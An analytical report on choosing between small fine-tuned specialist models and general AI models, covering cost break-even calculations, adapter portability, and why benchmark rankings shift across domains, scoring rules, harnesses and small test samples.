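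No outside group appears to have published a test of the model against the same rivals. The closest independent measure is BIRD's public leaderboard, where a Google system led with 80.04% in June, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. That score is for a different set of questions, so it doesn't show which system is better. Bridgewater helped fund the research, and the model was again trained on Thinking Machines' Tinker service.

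This isn't a small model either. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that the original Kimi K2 needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory and $240,000 of hardware. Truly small models have done worse at this job. In *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026), tuning greatly improved a small Qwen model, but it still got only about 55% of queries right. The paper calls that good enough for production, which seems optimistic.

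### Which jobs suit a small specialist?

In the successful cases, inputs and outputs follow a fixed pattern, so the model does not need broad knowledge or the ability to chat. Many routine steps inside larger AI systems, such as filling in a form or calling a tool, fit this pattern. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

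The builder also needs plenty of examples with reliable answers. *Small Fine-tuned Models are All You Need* (Webb, 2025) suggests that 1,000 can be enough, though Webb works for a company that sells tuning. The database-query model needed only about 2,500, but experts checked them in up to four rounds.

Tuning can help more when the answers are not public. General models can't have learned the preferences of Bridgewater's investors or one hospital's readmission patterns, which helped Lang1.

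Some organisations cannot send their data to an outside company, so a small model is valuable to them simply because they can run it on their own hardware. The same cost analysis lists a small Mistral model that runs on one $2,000 graphics card. When a model runs locally, data can still leak through logs and poorly secured disks.

A general model is the better choice when requests vary, the rules change often or nobody can say what a correct answer looks like. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark, for example, tests whether models can investigate a client's tax records and spot problems the client missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%. A specialist built on DeepSeek would start from a much lower pass rate, and a few thousand training examples might not cover the range of clients.

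Low volume can rule out tuning even when a small model is otherwise the better choice. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) calculates that 10,000 medical cases a year would cost $72 with its small model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The saving of $38 to $56 a year would not pay for an hour of a doctor's time to label examples, although the paper calls the difference material.

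### A break-even calculation

If tuning a model costs F and saves s per task compared with using a general model, the project breaks even after F/s tasks. On PRBench, Claude Opus 5.5 at its high setting scored 54.2% at $0.26 per task, while Noeri's cheapest version scored 57.4% at $0.0214, a saving of $0.2386 per task. Assuming that preparing the data, training and testing cost $100,000, the project breaks even after about 419,000 tasks. That takes just over eight months at 50,000 tasks a month, but about seven years at 5,000.

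The calculation changes if a cheaper general model matches the specialist's quality after six months. At 50,000 tasks a month, the firm will have saved $71,580 by then and still have $28,420 to recover.

| Price of the new general model, per task | Saving per task after six months | Tasks needed in total | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new model | $0.2386 | 419,000 | 8.4 |
| $0.10 | $0.0786 | 662,000 | 13.2 |
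| $0.05 | $0.0286 | 1,294,000 | 25.9 |
| $0.02 | none | never breaks even | – |

In the last case, the firm would have to process about 70,000 tasks a month to recover its money before the new model arrived.

Claude Opus 5.5 may also be the wrong comparison. Untuned DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.0181 per task, slightly less than the specialist, so most of the apparent saving comes from switching to a cheap model, not tuning it. The $100,000 is therefore worth spending only if the specialist gives better answers. If better answers save $1 of staff time per task, the firm breaks even after about 100,000 tasks, but if they save 10 cents, it needs over a million.

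A firm that uses its own hardware also pays for idle machines, so its cost per task depends on how heavily it uses them. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found that one self-hosted model became cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro only above roughly 1.5 to 2 requests a second, although a simpler calculation had made it look cheaper at any volume. In *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026), a task with 144,000 queries a month cost $29 on a hosted open-weight model, which was less than owning the hardware.

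Cost may not decide whether a small tuned model is worth building. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a local tuned model with a cheap commercial service and finds that price barely matters below tens of millions of decisions. Privacy, the need to audit each decision and the accuracy required matter more.

### How long the advantage lasts

A specialised model's lead can disappear quickly when general models are improving at the same task. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, DeepSeek's V4 Flash overtook the larger V4 Pro on independent tests after one more round of fine-tuning. Capability per parameter is also rising, so a firm may soon be able to replace its specialised model with an untuned one of the same size.

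Models have improved more slowly at writing database queries. Thinking Machines reports that the top score on BIRD's leaderboard rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. But the leading system has changed in that time. Snowflake announced that its 32-billion-parameter SQL model was more accurate than any other, open or proprietary, and both general and specialist systems have since passed it. The corrected examples used to train Bridgewater's model are now public, so any developer can train on them. A model trained on private labels should keep its lead for longer.

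The owner of a specialist model can tune a newer base model, but an adapter fits only the model it was made for. The next generation may have a different number of layers or a different vocabulary, as in the upgrades that *Heirloom* examines, so the old adapter's matrices no longer fit. Even when the shapes match, performance can suffer. *ReLoRA* (2026) put old adapters on updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and every combination did worse than the original pairing of adapter and model.

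Retraining usually solves the problem if the firm still has its training examples, but *Cross-LoRA* (2025) warns that these are often unavailable. Another method, which takes less compute, is to subtract the old base model's parameters from the old tuned model's and add the difference to the new base model's. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) found that this often performed nearly as well as full retraining, but it requires the old and new base models to have matching parameters.

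Renewing the model costs much less than building the first version because the firm can reuse the labels, but it still has to train and test the new model. If that costs $30,000, the firm needs about 126,000 tasks to recover the money at the original saving of $0.2386 per task. At the smaller saving of $0.0286, it needs over a million, and would probably do better to switch to the new general model.

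## Why do model rankings change between domains and tasks?

The same models mostly rank as strong or weak across tests, but the order of closely matched models varies much more. Buyers usually have to choose between these closely matched models. Some of the variation reflects real strengths in particular fields. The rest comes from how much each model was trained for a test, how testers ran and scored it, and chance.

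### How far rankings agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in coding.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman named the common factor *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for the same pattern in 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on.

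In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. All its weights are positive, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating software but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude.

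Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two components accounted for over 90% of the variation. The first again measures general ability. The second has coding and tasks with very long inputs at one end, and web research and competition mathematics at the other. Their program could use a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other scores with a typical error of 3.9 points.

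The 90% figure is less conclusive than it sounds. Scores filled less than a quarter of the table, so the researchers calculated the figure on small blocks without gaps, such as 11 models on seven benchmarks or six models on 13. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two components were bound to cover a lot of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one earlier study that found three factors and another that found only one. An error of 3.9 points is also larger than the gap between many leading models.

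Tests also rank models more consistently when the models differ widely in ability. Almost any test will rank GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a separate strength or weakness on that test, and that these strengths and weaknesses have a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between two tests is 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.80. Among leading models, whose general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation is 3²/(3² + 5²), or 0.26. Size can therefore predict rankings well across a broad set of models but help little in choosing from a shortlist.

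### Uneven practice

Models have specific strengths partly because their developers prepare them for different tests. A developer can train a model on thousands of exam-style questions without using any from the exam itself. Researchers call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from contamination, where the training data includes the actual exam questions. A weaker model can outrank a stronger one just because it was trained on more questions like those in the test.

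Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same task-specific training before testing it. They used 61 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a copy of every model on the same examples and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then tested each of the 1,464 tuned models on the benchmark it was tuned for.

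The average Kendall's tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average about how to order roughly 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The table shows the average tau for some of the fields.

| Tests compared | Without practice | With equal practice |
|---|---|---|
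| Mathematics with mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine with medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics with medicine | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Science with medicine | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Science with mathematics | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Without practice, model rankings on the two mathematics tests agreed slightly less with each other than with rankings on the medical tests, so a high score on one mathematics test was no special reason to expect a high rank on the other. Practice largely fixed that, but agreement between science and mathematics remained clearly lower, so some differences between fields seem to be real. But each of these three fields had only two tests.

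Equal practice also made scale a better predictor. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on that component. For base models, loss on ordinary recent text before practice was a good guide to test rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while improving its answers.

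Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, which would help base models most. The models are small by current standards, and most of the tests are multiple-choice. A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), used reinforcement learning for the practice and did not need the benchmarks' training data. This made the model rankings on the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar.

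These results matter most to someone choosing a base model to tune. A bank with its own labelled examples should probably start from the strongest general model it can afford to run, even if another model scores higher on a finance exam. Someone who will use a model without tuning it still needs the ordinary ranking, because they benefit from any training the developer has already done on similar tasks.

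Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it helps on every task, or they may have many separate skills that developers improve at the same time. Zhang and colleagues' results give some support to both. A common factor across the tests largely determined how well each model did after practice, but the models still needed separate practice for each test. If the skills are mostly separate, general models should be weakest where developers have had no training data, as with Bridgewater's private judgements.

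### What the scoring rewards

Two people can rank the same answers differently if they disagree about how heavily to penalise mistakes. Most tests give zero marks for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to penalise guessing. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software.

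Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) ranks models in three ways. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering partially. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, or 100 × (c − h(1 − c)), where c is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate.

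A different model led on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but was not in the top three on either of the other measures.

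Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With the figures above, Claude is better than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. That may be true for someone collecting ideas for an article, who will check each one anyway, but it is unlikely to be true for a nurse looking up a dose.

The hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. It is more useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, so when that model couldn't answer correctly, it guessed more often than it declined.

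Developers can change this behaviour without reducing a model's knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. A specialist product could therefore gain an advantage by declining more questions, even if it answered no more of them correctly than its rivals.

The weights in an overall ranking reflect these choices, but the ranking itself doesn't show them. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' main index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A law firm might reasonably reverse those weights. Differences in what graders reward may also help explain why different models lead Medmarks' checkable and open-ended benchmarks, and why two physician studies disagreed about OpenEvidence.

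### How testers run the model

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules a model has to work out as it goes. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two results for GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. The model scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Claude leads by almost 9 points when both models use the standard setup, but trails by 21 when GPT-6.2 Astra uses the adapted one.

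The standard setup is the fairer comparison, but it may still suit one company's model better than another's. The 100% shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with suitable software around it. These figures don't show what Claude would score in a setup adapted for Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for an earlier version of the model, which probably also depends on a favourable setup, given how the newer model did in the standard one.

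Smaller choices in testing also affect scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can move by 1 to 3 points when testers run the same prompts again, and by more than 5 points when they change the harness that runs the model. In medicine, removing the answer choices changed scores by far more. Published tables often combine scores from several companies, each with its own settings.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tries to separate the model's contribution from the harness's by analysing several benchmarks together. On some benchmarks, the resulting ranking still closely matched the published one, with a rank correlation of at least 0.85. Estimates from a single benchmark matched less well because there were too few combinations of model and harness. If every model runs in only one harness, adding more tasks can't separate the model's effect from the harness's.

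### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A benchmark separates two models best when it is moderately difficult for both. Epoch AI models the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped logistic function of general ability. In its simplest form, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the benchmark's difficulty.

Take two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows their expected scores on three tests.

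| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = −4) | 97.1% | 98.9% | 1.8 points |
| Moderate (d = 0) | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points |
| Hard (d = 4) | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.8 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but on the easy and hard tests the difference in scores would often be too small to distinguish from noise. A buyer who saw only the easy test might conclude that the cheaper model was just as good. The DeepSeek models' tie in medicine and the similar scores on short programming tasks may be examples of this.

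A single revision can move a real test from one end of the curve to the other. Paul reports in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. A test with scores that low is hard for every model and gives little information about which is best. Within months, models were scoring high enough on ARC-AGI-3 for the test to separate them.

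However, scores can fall on a new test without changing the ranking. Scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, but the models stayed in the same order. Paul also found that rankings hardly changed when researchers paraphrased the questions (tau above 0.9). This makes it less likely that the rankings depend on models memorising the exact wording of questions, but a model trained on a type of question will also do well on a paraphrase.

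### When two ranks are really a tie

A test contains only a sample of the possible questions, so every score has a margin of error. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose model A scores 84% and model B scores 80%. On 100 questions, the 95% margin of error for B is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 7.8 points. On 1,000 questions it is 2.5 points, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The table gives the intervals.

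| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 76.8 to 91.2% | 81.7 to 86.3% |
| Model B's score | 72.2 to 87.8% | 77.5 to 82.5% |
| A's lead, different questions for each model | −6.6 to 14.6 points | 0.6 to 7.4 points |
| A's lead, same questions for both | −3.8 to 11.8 points | 1.5 to 6.5 points |

With 100 questions, the interval for A's lead includes zero, so the test can't show which model is better. With 1,000 questions it can, even though the two models' own intervals still overlap slightly. It is better to calculate an interval for the lead than to use the common shortcut of checking whether the models' intervals overlap, which misses some real differences.

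The interval in the last row is narrower because both models face the same easy and hard questions, so only the questions on which they differ affect the result. The calculation assumes that, out of every 100 questions, A alone gets 10 right and B alone gets 6 right. If A alone gets b of the n questions right and B alone gets c right, the margin for the lead is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Benchmark tables rarely include b and c, so readers usually have to use the wider interval.

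At the same rate of disagreement, confirming a one-point lead would take about 6,000 questions. Many current tests are far smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a model that passes half of them has a margin of error of about 12 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists another test with 59 scenarios, each run three times. Repeating the test averages out random variation between runs, but the score still depends on which 59 scenarios were chosen.

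A long leaderboard will almost certainly show differences between some models that are equally good. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about nine or ten of those pairs would appear to differ significantly. The models could still be ranked from first to twentieth, and the ranking would look as orderly as one based on real differences.

### Do medical models lead in cardiology?

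Splitting a test into specialties makes the samples smaller still. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to choose the correct diagnosis from four options in complex published cases, each with several kinds of evidence such as scans, blood tests and microscope images. The researchers divided the 398 English cases into eight groups of specialties. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, the three medical models averaged 64.1%, the five proprietary general models 60.0% and the largest open-weight general models 46.2%. The researchers conclude that specialist training can matter more than size in these fields.

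The group appears to contain only 13 cases, seven in cardiology and six in respiratory medicine, because every model tested in the usual way has a cardiology score that is a multiple of one-seventh and a respiratory score that is a multiple of one-sixth. The 4.1-point lead over the proprietary models therefore equals about half a case. Two of the medical models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu, got 10 of the 13 right, as did Claude Opus 4.5, while the third medical model, Med-Mantis, got 5 right. A 95% interval for 10 out of 13 runs from about 50% to 92%.

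Other results from the same group also suggest that the ranking may be due to chance. InternVL3.5 8B, a small general model, got 8 right, one more than GPT-5.2. The researchers propose that medical training teaches models how heart physiology relates to heart traces, which is plausible, but 13 cases are too few to test it. With eight groups, one could easily have produced a surprising ranking by chance.

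The results are much clearer on the full English set, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.6%. The two medical models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu, scored 38.7% and 36.9%. Both beat their base model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which scored 33.9%, so medical training may have helped a little, but not nearly enough to close the gap with the frontier models.

Finer divisions can be informative when there is enough data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compares rankings for particular languages and tasks with rankings from random groups. Preferences between models were much clearer within the language and task groups, which suggests that these divisions captured real differences. MEDSYN's researchers could run a similar check by repeatedly drawing 13 random cases and counting how often the medical models came out ahead.

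MEDSYN also contains a change in ranking too large to explain by chance. In a second task, models and two senior physicians listed the possible diagnoses for each English case. GPT-5.2's lists included the right diagnosis in 88.6% of cases and the physicians' lists in 77.1%. When they picked one diagnosis from the four options, the physicians were right in 72.1% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 60.5%. GPT-5 graded the lists and may have favoured a model from its own family, but Claude Opus 4.5 also beat the physicians on the lists and lost to them on the final choice. A hospital could therefore reasonably use such a model to suggest diagnoses and leave the final choice to its doctors.
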